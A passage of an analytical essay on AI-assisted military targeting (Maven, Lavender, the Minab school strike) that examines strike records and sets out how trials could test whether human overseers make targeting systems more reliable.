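If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. More frequent strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths in the threefold rise, and deadlier strikes for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 of 64 to about 31 of 153, but this increase is less certain than the increase in strikes. A gap at least that large would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if the underlying share had not changed.

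Much else changed at the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required commanders there to have near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would harm no civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The "before" period includes some months under the new rules, which makes the comparison even less clear.

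Changes of president greatly affected the number of strikes in Somalia. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first four and 51 in Joe Biden's four. Maven grew throughout Biden's term, so the number of strikes evidently depended much more on policy than on the software.

Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed but concludes that no evidence supports the advocates' claim that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data justify that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven made targeting less accurate either. An army can identify targets more accurately and still make more wrong strikes. Suppose it attacks the 50 vehicles that the camera and the radar both label as targets, 9.5 of them wrongly. If better software halved the share of wrong calls and also tripled the number of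 strikes, the army would wrongly hit about 14 vehicles.

A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, and that the US military is now better prepared to win "in a responsible, precise, and technologically-dominant manner". The reply contained no accuracy data. The Intercept's article included no response from the Pentagon.

Shabibi also describes a strike during the October 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack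 killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding whose it was. The commander had to decide that in the middle of a raid. Software that detects more objects gives the overseer more objects to identify, and on a road used by farm workers most of the additional ones will be harmless.

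### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US forces hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. Bloomberg later counted more than 150, including at least 123 children.

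The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* reports that, according to preliminary findings leaked in March, American forces hit the school with a Tomahawk missile because their targeting information was outdated. The identification had probably been correct once, but nobody had updated it.

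People disagree about what part AI played. Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said that the base would have been on a list of fixed targets that analysts had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel, but it was unclear whether anyone did so in this case. In May, Lyngaas reported that AI's role was still unclear.

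In September, Bloomberg published an investigation into a strike on an Iranian school, based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* summarises its findings as flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts. His headline goes further than the reporting, which names AI as one of several contributing factors. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according to Palantalk's *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate, Ongoing Wars, Palantir in the Spotlight*.

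The two accounts may both be true. People may have made the original error by leaving an old entry on the list, and others may then have relied on software for checks that analysts used to do by hand. Maven outlines schools in blue, but only if the building is labelled as a school in its data. If the reviewer's map, the software and the target file all drew on the old entry, their agreement added no evidence that the target was valid, as with the outdated barracks in the discussion of shared errors.

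The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but has published no findings that would settle the matter. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. In October, sources told Bloomberg that senior officials wanted to hold the report back until after the November elections, although others said it had been almost complete for months. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That may well be true, but it doesn't explain how the people who decided on the Minab strike came to believe that the school was a military building.

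Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, and that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented it. The school even appeared in a list of Iranian businesses. The argument is strong because looking for reasons to doubt a target is a much easier job for a machine than proposing targets. If the machine raises a doubt that proves unfounded, people lose a few minutes reviewing it, whereas a wrongly proposed target may lead to deaths.

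Suppose a list of 1,000 fixed targets includes 10 buildings that have since become civilian. Software compares old and new images and flags 90% of the changed buildings, along with 10% of the others because of differences such as new roofs or parked lorries. It flags 108 buildings, 9 of which are now civilian. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes nine hours. If the reviewers recognise and remove 8 of the 9, two wrong entries remain on the list. Such a system would be an aid in the strict sense, and its main use would be to stop attacks. CNA, a research organisation in the United States, explored this neglected use of the technology in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*.

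The check works only if somebody runs it and has the authority to remove a target. Officials told Albergotti that image comparison was already available on request, and a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to ask. Lawfare published a broader criticism, which holds that the cause was the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets and that whether AI was part of it is irrelevant. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there is a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review".

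### Several sources and one wrong belief

Two older cases show that people can misread several sources at once even without image-recognition software. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter and fired about seven minutes after take-off.

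The crew had radar, a device that reads aircraft transponders, radio and a timetable of civilian flights. The Navy's investigation compared the crew's reports with the recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the recordings showed it climbing. An operator reported a military transponder code, but the system had recorded only a civilian one. The investigators thought the operator's equipment had probably still been pointed at the airport and had picked up a military aircraft there. If so, two sensors were observing different aircraft, and the crew took the result as confirmation.

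The ship sent most of its warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The airliner's failure to answer also seemed like evidence that it was hostile, but an airliner that can't hear a call stays silent just as an attacker would, so silence on that frequency had a likelihood ratio of about 1. The flight was in the timetable but had left 27 minutes late, and the sailor who checked did not find it.

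In this case the machine's data were correct and the crew introduced the errors. The investigators concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part, because the crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit. The captain of a nearby frigate, who was not in the gun battle, followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat. The displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings under fire. A simple arrow on the screen might have corrected them, though it is hard to say what a better aid would have changed.

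The other case took place in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, recount that a drone strike killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker for a US charity. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack using a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts followed the aid worker's white Corolla for about eight hours, at times with as many as six drones, and mistook the water containers he loaded for explosives. The military first called the strike a success and admitted the mistake about three weeks later.

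The surveillance was extensive but added little evidence. Suppose one car among 10,000 in the city carries a bomb, and one car in ten is a white Corolla. A reliable tip about the model then narrows the search to 1,000 cars, 999 of them harmless. Following one of these for eight hours helps only if a bomber would behave differently from an ordinary driver, and many ordinary drivers give colleagues lifts and load containers. Six drones filming the same car don't change this, because they all record the same ambiguous behaviour.

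An Air Force general who reviewed the strike found that confirmation bias had contributed to it, meaning that the team interpreted new information to fit what it already believed. He also said that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though a viewer had to be looking for the child to notice, and the team was looking for a bomber. He recommended procedures to counter this bias. In practice, that means giving someone the job of arguing that the target is innocent, and that person needs to work from something other than the team's interpretation of the video.

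### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous intelligence officers, said that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants and had at one point marked as many as 37,000. They said that a manual check of a sample had found that about 90% of the marked people belonged to the groups, and that officers then often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

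The 90% figure is a positive predictive value, so the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. The check that the officers described could remove only some of these errors, because a reviewer who checks only the target's sex rejects the women the system has marked but approves every man it has marked by mistake. The sources also said that the number of marked people depended on where the army set the threshold. Lowering it would add weaker cases, and a 90% figure measured at a higher threshold would no longer apply.

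The army replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

Reliability depends less on whether the software counts as AI than on what the analysts did with its output. An independent check against other sources could remove many of the wrong identifications, but a 20-second look could remove very few. The two sides disagree about how the analysts checked the output, and neither has published records that would resolve it. The 90% figure also depends on how intelligence staff defined membership and what evidence they used to check the identifications. If they used the same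 intercepted calls that produced the score, the check would confirm some of the system's errors.

The army also argues that its AI systems make attacks more precise, according to Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death*. The essay quotes Abraham's contrary view that AI gave the army the effects of carpet bombing with the legitimacy of a data-driven campaign. The public numbers again measure volume. Just Security cites an army statement that it had completed more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days of the war, about one every three minutes. The statement covers all targets, not just those connected with Lavender, and does not include the share that the army had identified correctly.

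### Why strike records rarely test the claim

To show that people with AI identify targets better than people without it, analysts need cases handled both ways under similar conditions. Commanders have no reason to arrange that in a war. Once a system is in general use, there may be almost no cases handled without it. Foreign Policy in Focus reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The remaining strikes would make a poor control group because there were few of them and they probably differed in urgency or type of target. A comparison with an earlier war has the same problem as in Somalia, where the rules changed along with the software.

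Strike records also leave out most of the relevant cases. If an army attacks only the vehicles that the camera and radar both label as targets, it has records of about 50 attacks, but no comparable records of the 9.5 targets it let go or the 940.5 harmless vehicles it correctly left alone. Perfect investigations of the attacks would show what share of the attacked vehicles were targets (the positive predictive value), but not the hit rate or the false alarm rate, so a system that made an army miss half of its real targets could look excellent.

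Investigations of real strikes are far from perfect, because the strike often destroys the evidence and the attacker usually controls the inquiry. The US military's Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that a 2018 strike in Somalia had killed five "terrorists", but admitted a year later that the dead included a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2019). In its *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report*, AFRICOM then announced a new investigation of a strike near El Burr on 1 April 2018, after civil society groups supplied more information. Looser targeting standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants, according to The Intercept (2020).

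Military records of civilian deaths also depend on the standard of proof. Africa Command requires evidence that its strikes more probably than not caused the harm. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, it concluded that reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025 did not meet that standard. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency had recorded 12 civilian deaths there during both ground fighting and air strikes, so its count can't establish who caused each one. Official admissions can also come late. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report to Congress in which the Pentagon acknowledged the deaths from two attacks in Yemen more than a year after they happened.

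Unrecognised errors make any targeting procedure look better than it is. In the vehicle example, 81% of the attacks would hit real targets. If investigators discovered only half of the mistaken attacks, the recorded share would be 90%. The bias can also differ between two periods. If witnesses in Somalia had found it easier to report deaths after 2017, Airwars would have recorded more harm per strike even with no change in the strikes.

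Finally, analysts may not be able to tell which strikes involved AI. The number of American strikes that Maven assisted remains classified, and the military itself may not know. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that American officials had spoken publicly about using computer vision to find targets, and that the military later accepted that a strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. When reporters asked whether AI had helped select the target, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Maven's part in the Barisha attack became public only seven years later, through Manson's book.

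## What test would support the claim for a particular targeting system?

Strike records leave out the vehicles an army chose not to strike, and often the true identity of those it hit. A military that wants to know whether its overseers make a targeting system more reliable therefore has to run a trial. The trial can support the claim only for the software version, sensors, working procedure and level of operator training it tested.

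### Separating the people, the machine and the sensors

Trained operators alone, the machine alone and the two together should all judge the same vehicles. In their presentation on military testing, *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) observe that testers have concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it works with its operators.

The operators working alone need the same camera and radar feeds as the team, and the same time per vehicle. If they see only the camera feed, testers will credit the aid with a gain that came from the radar. If the team gets 60 seconds and the lone operators get 30, the extra time may explain the result.

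Running every arm of the test once with the camera alone and once with the camera and radar shows how much of the gain comes from corroboration between the sensors and how much from the human. The table assumes the reviewer described earlier, who passes 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets and makes errors independently of the sensors.

| Out of 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them targets | Camera only | Camera and radar |
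|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 45 targets found, 95 false calls | 40.5 found, 9.5 false calls |
| Reviewer checks the software's "target" labels | 40.5 found, 9.5 false calls | 36.5 found, 1 false call |

Suppose a developer compares only a camera with software and a new system that adds a radar and a human reviewer, and false calls fall from 95 to 1. Adding either the radar or the reviewer alone would have cut them to 9.5, but the developer may present the whole drop as the value of human oversight.

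Testers should also run the machine at its best setting. If a miss is as bad as a false call, the camera's software makes 100 errors in the table. A stricter criterion would cut that to about 30 (about 22 misses and 7 false calls) without a radar or a reviewer. Software that pooled the raw evidence from both sensors would make about 12 errors at its best setting, fewer than the 14.5 made by the team in the table's bottom right corner. A team using that better software might do better still, but testers would have to show it. They should choose the setting on separate practice vehicles, because choosing it on the test vehicles would make the machine look more accurate than it is.

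An operator who judges the same vehicle twice may remember it. Testers can avoid this by splitting the vehicles in half. Some operators judge the first half alone and the second half with the aid, and the others do the reverse. Different people then judge each vehicle with and without the aid, and differences in skill between the groups largely cancel out. The order of the sessions should also vary, so that practice and tiredness do not favour either condition.

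For each vehicle, testers should log the true identity, the operator's unaided answer, the machine's answer and the final decision. Campagner and colleagues note that the two answers and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Two of these matter because no rule for settling disagreements can produce them. They occur when the operator and the machine are both right but the final decision is wrong, or both are wrong but the final decision is right. Finding these patterns for an individual operator requires an extra session in which the operator commits to an answer before seeing the machine's. That changes the procedure, so testers should keep the session's results apart from the main comparison unless operators will work that way in the field.

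### Establishing the right answers

On a range, testers can position tanks, lorries and decoys and record where each one stands, so they know what each vehicle is. They can also give the same model of tank to both sides, and should then score identification of type and ownership separately.

Footage from real operations is more realistic but harder to label. The people who decide each object's true identity need evidence that none of the judges in the trial had, such as a report from someone who reached the vehicle. They should not see the software's labels. If they work from the same images as the software, they will make some of the same mistakes, which will then count as correct answers in the trial.

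Small errors in the reference labels can greatly distort the measured hit rate when targets are rare. Suppose a test has 50 real targets and 950 non-targets, and the labellers wrongly record 1% of the non-targets as targets. That adds 9.5 false entries. The camera finds 45 of the real targets but flags only about 1 of the false ones, so the labelling errors alone lower its measured hit rate from 90% to 77%.

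Vehicles whose identity nobody could establish are often distant or half-hidden, so dropping them from the results raises everyone's score and may hide the cases where the team differs most from its members. Testers should report how many there were, and how the result would change if all of them had been targets or none had.

A person's status is even harder to establish. Actors can play a farmer guarding animals or a fighter, but whether the conduct in a scene makes someone a lawful target is a legal judgement. Lawyers who know the full script could make that judgement before the trial, and testers could report separately on scenes where the lawyers disagree. A trial with vehicles on a range does not support claims about identifying people.

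### Rare targets and the cost of each error

If half of the test vehicles are targets, testers can calculate that the camera's positive predictive value would fall from 90% in the test to 32% at a 5% base rate. They can't correct the operators' behaviour this way, because operators have good reason to say "target" more readily when every second vehicle is a target than when one in twenty is, and their attention declines over long stretches without one. The test arms that include people therefore need a realistic base rate. Software that judges each image separately gives the same answers whatever the mix, so testers can run it on as many additional targets as they can find.

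The realistic base rate of targets will differ between places, so testers should report the positive predictive value at several base rates. When the camera and radar agree on "target", they are right 45% of the time at a base rate of 1%, 81% at 5% and 90% at 10%.

Testers should also report the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a team has reduced one kind of error by making more of the other. To decide whether such a trade is worthwhile, someone responsible for using the system has to state how many false calls are as bad as one miss. With both sensors, the reviewer in the table prevents 8.5 false calls but loses 4 targets, so adding the reviewer helps only if a miss is less than about 2.1 times as bad as a false call.

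That ratio has to be written down before the results come in, because a developer who picks it afterwards can usually find one that makes the team look better than the human or the machine alone. The ratio can vary with the object, since mistaking an ambulance for a target may count for far more than mistaking an abandoned lorry for one.

### How many vehicles the trial needs

Suppose the team is right on three more vehicles in every hundred than the machine. The strength of this evidence depends on how the gain arises. The overseer might correct the machine on 6% of the vehicles and spoil a right answer on 3%. Only these 9% help show whether the team or the machine is better, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes/no results, compares the number of corrections with the number of spoiled answers and calculates how easily chance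 alone could produce such a gap.

The number of vehicles needed is:

n = (1.96 × √q + 0.84 × √(q − g²))² ÷ g²

Here g is the gain and q is the share of vehicles whose answers change. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good judges. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size g if it exists. With g = 0.03 and q = 0.09, the formula gives 0.704 ÷ 0.0009, or about 780 vehicles. In a trial of that size, about 47 wrong answers would be corrected and 23 right answers spoiled.

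| Gain over the machine | Vehicles that change between right and wrong | Vehicles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 9% | 280 |
| 3 points | 5% | 430 |
| 3 points | 9% | 780 |
| 3 points | 20% | 1,740 |
| 1 point | 9% | 7,060 |

An overseer who overrides the machine often therefore needs a larger trial to prove the same gain, because the extra changes mostly add noise.

To show synergy, the team has to beat both the machine alone and the operators alone, in separate tests. Because the team must pass both tests, evaluators don't have to decide in advance whether the machine or the operators are better, or pick the higher of two noisy scores afterwards. They also don't need a statistical correction for running two tests, because a lucky result in one is not enough.

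Requiring the team to beat both the human and the machine reduces the test's power when the two are about equally good. Two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time. Raising each test's power to 90% increases the chance of passing both to 81% but requires about 1,050 vehicles. If one is much weaker than the other, the team will beat it easily, and 780 vehicles may be enough.

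These figures assume that every judgement is independent. If ten operators judge each vehicle with the aid, and their gains over the machine on the same vehicle have a correlation of 0.3, their ten judgements count as only 2.7 independent ones, as with ten correlated sensors. The trial then needs about 290 vehicles and 2,900 judgements instead of 780 judgements. Results from the same operator can also be correlated. If each operator judges 100 vehicles and that correlation is just 0.02, the trial needs about three times the original 780 judgements, from 23 operators instead of 8.

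Showing that false calls are very rare takes even more vehicles. If the system's false alarm rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5%, chance of making no false calls on 3,000 non-targets. A test on about 3,000 non-targets with no false calls therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. One false call raises the requirement to about 4,740 non-targets, and two raise it to about 6,300. The non-targets must be different vehicles, since 3,000 frames of the same lorry amount to roughly one case.

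The system's false alarm rate must be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. The team with both sensors and a reviewer has a false alarm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, so it would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 non-targets without a false alarm. A system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 74% chance.

If 5% of the vehicles are targets, a trial with 3,000 non-targets needs about 158 targets. Having one operator judge each vehicle alone and another judge it with the aid would take about 6,300 judgements. At 30 seconds a vehicle, 32 operators could make them in about an hour and forty minutes each. Repeating these judgements with only the camera would double the number of operators to 64. The trial would be large, but its cost would be small compared with that of a major weapon programme.

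Even this trial would provide little information about misses. With 158 targets and 9% of them changing between found and missed, it could reliably detect a gain in the hit rate only if the gain were about seven points or more. Detecting a three-point gain would take 780 targets, or 15,600 vehicles at a 5% base rate. Militaries will rarely run a trial that large, so they should publish the range of hit rates consistent with the data and not report an undetected difference as no difference.

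### Conditions the designers did not choose

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. Testers must therefore choose which conditions to test, and the developer should not make that choice. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on summer images of targets in the open and then given winter images of partly concealed ones. A developer who holds both the training and test images can easily leave out winter images by accident.

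An average gain can hide a serious loss in one condition. If the team gains six points in clear weather, which makes up 80% of the trial, and loses nine points in snow, its average gain is still three points. Each condition therefore needs its own result, but a trial will seldom include enough vehicles to prove a gain in all of them. A more modest test is to rule out, in each condition, a loss larger than a commander would accept. Ruling out a loss of more than five points against the team's better member takes about 280 vehicles per condition, if the two are equally accurate and their answers differ on 9% of vehicles.

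A test can easily include bad weather and unfamiliar vehicle types. Deception is harder to test, because a fixed set of decoys shows only whether the system can cope with those decoys. A separate team should learn which sensors the system uses, design the decoys, see the results and try again, as an enemy would.

Testers should make sensors fail in ways that the software may not detect. Everyone notices a blank screen, but a frozen image or data from a radar pointed a few metres to one side still looks normal. Testers also have to place some of the vehicles in the last hour of a full watch, because a session of an hour and forty minutes will not produce fatigue.

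Finally, the trial needs enough software errors to measure how operators deal with them. When the software accepts only labels on which the camera and radar agree, it makes 19 errors per 1,000 vehicles, so a trial with 780 vehicles will contain about 15. Testers can add another 20, preferably real errors that the software made elsewhere, since random ones would be too easy to catch. Adding many more would lead operators to distrust the software. Testers should score the added errors separately, because including them in the main comparison would make the software look worse than it is and unfairly favor the team.

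The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found little research or guidance on evaluating teams at the limits of what their AI can do, so testers have few established methods to follow.

### What official rules require

The best-known rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons include systems that identify potential targets and point them out to operators. The directive covers only weapon systems, so software that proposes targets on a headquarters map may fall outside it.

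The directive requires the weapons it covers to go through "realistic system developmental and operational test and evaluation". Together with training and doctrine, the tests have to provide sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt. Scharre (2023) notes that the previous version said "ensure" instead of "provide sufficient confidence", and he calls the new requirement softer. The new wording is arguably more honest, since no finite trial can ensure that a weapon will work as expected, but the directive gives no number for how much confidence is sufficient.

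Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, which does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. This definition reflects the trade-off between false calls and misses, but leaves others to decide how many misses are acceptable to avoid one false call.

In December 2024, the Department of Defense's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) set more detailed requirements for systems that contain AI. Several match the trial described here. Testers must keep a data set that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. The test strategy must report precision (positive predictive value) and recall (hit rate), and include a plan for evaluating the human–machine team. Testers must also examine whether users can recognise and react to unexpected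 behaviour.

The manual requires testers to evaluate the team, and they "may include" tests of the AI model as a standalone component. It doesn't require testing operators without the aid, although it builds on general testing rules in companion documents. It also excludes generative AI until testing methods mature. That category includes large language models, which Manson says helped to raise Maven's daily number of targets.

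So neither the directive nor the manual requires comparing the human–machine team with both the human alone and the machine alone. A system could satisfy them even if its overseers made it less accurate than the software alone, or if the software made its operators no more accurate than before. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebooks couldn't require the comparison either, because they are only advisory. The one on AI-enabled systems describes early testing of human–machine teaming and of calibrated trust as critical. The later *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) calls for iterative evaluation of systems that remove human operators or greatly reduce their involvement.

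Adding the two missing arms, the software alone and the operators alone, would take little work compared with what the rules already require. The software can process the test images overnight, and the operators are already there for the team trial.

### Synergy as evidence about a process

Even if a system passes the whole trial, a commander who later receives one of its identifications cannot tell whether that one is right. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) consider what a record of human and machine together outperforming either alone can contribute to a decision like the commander's.

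They list four weaknesses of synergy as a standard. It lacks a firm theoretical basis. Researchers can measure it only afterward, when the answers are known, so no one can use it during a decision to choose which judgment to trust. It is relative, so two poor judges can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and an overall gain can hide a loss for some group of cases. It ignores the size of the gain and the effort needed to get it.

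Their answer draws on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this account, synergy in past cases is one piece of evidence that a particular way of combining a person and a machine is reliable for a particular task. It has to be considered alongside other evidence, such as whether results stay stable when the software changes, whether the task measured is the task that matters, and whether the people are competent and the organisation well governed. All of this affects how reasonable it is for someone else, such as a patient or a regulator, to accept the result.

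Trust in targeting depends on the whole process, meaning the task, the procedure and the AI together, so a change to any of them weakens the earlier evidence. A trial that allowed two minutes per vehicle is weak evidence for a unit that takes 20 seconds. Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to look for efficient gains, because an improvement that depends on constant monitoring or long deliberation may only have moved the burden onto the user.

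Synergy alone does not show that a team is reliable. A human who is right 55% of the time and a machine that is right 60% of the time might reach 65% together, which is synergy, but the team would still be wrong about a third of the vehicles. A team that is right 96% of the time has no synergy if its machine alone is right 97% of the time, yet it is far more reliable. Synergy does show that the overseer is adding information and not merely approving labels, which is some reason to expect the overseer to catch errors in future. The trial also has to report the team's absolute error rates, because these determine whether it is reliable enough to use.

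### Which result permits which claim

| Result of the trial | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Team beats operators alone but not the machine | The aid helps the operators. Nothing shows that the operators help the machine. |
| Team beats the machine but not operators alone | The operators correct the machine. The aid may save time, but it has not made them more accurate. |
| Team beats each member in its own test | The team is more reliable than either, in the tested conditions and at the stated cost of errors. |
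| Team beats both on average but loses badly in one condition | The same claim, without that condition. |
| Two sensors beat one, but the team does not beat the software with two sensors | Corroboration between sensors helps. The overseer's contribution remains unproven. |
| Team makes fewer false calls and more misses than the machine | The team makes fewer false identifications. "More reliable" holds only if the stated cost ratio favours the trade. |
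| Team beats both, but its error rates exceed what the commander can accept | There is synergy, and the system is not fit for use. |
| No clear difference | No claim that the team is better, and none that it is equal unless the data exclude a meaningful gap. |
| No false call on 3,000 varied non-targets | The false alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000 for non-targets of that kind, with 95% confidence. |

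### Checks after deployment

The directive requires autonomous weapons that need senior approval to be monitored for changes in their environment, data or use that could cause failures. The 2024 manual requires timely detection of drift in the data, and support for returning to an earlier version or a safer mode when performance becomes a problem. Both requirements concern the system more than the human overseer, whose performance can also decline.

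The most direct way to test the overseer is to include cases with known answers. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons into the scans of real bags. A military could slip false "target" labels into the reviewer's queue and remove them before anything reaches a weapon. Out of 20 false labels, a careful reviewer who passes 10% would approve about 2. A reviewer who approves half without looking and checks the rest carefully would approve about 11. If 6 or more approvals triggered an alarm, the careful reviewer would be wrongly flagged about 1% of the time, and the hurried one would be missed less than 1% of the time.

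Ordinary logs help show when to look more closely. In the example with two sensors, a careful reviewer rejects about a quarter of the flagged vehicles, and one who approves half without looking rejects an eighth. A falling rejection rate could also mean that the software has improved, and the known cases show which explanation is right. An unusual number of conflicts between the sensors is another reason to look. The expected number is 180 per 1,000 vehicles, and chance alone would rarely move it below 156 or above 204.

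Analysts learn little about missed targets from these checks, so they also have to search images without the software's marks. Lowrance and colleagues recommend adding the misses and false detections they find to the training data. That improves the software, but those images can no longer be used to test it, and nobody has yet measured how well the human-machine team performs with the retrained version.

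For that reason, every test result needs a condition under which it expires. Under the directive, a previously approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Identification aids that fall outside that review could follow the same rule, with the trial repeated on a small scale after each software update and in full before a move to a new theatre. Each repeat should also test the operators without the aid, because if the software fails, the commander needs to know how well they can still identify targets after a year of relying on it.
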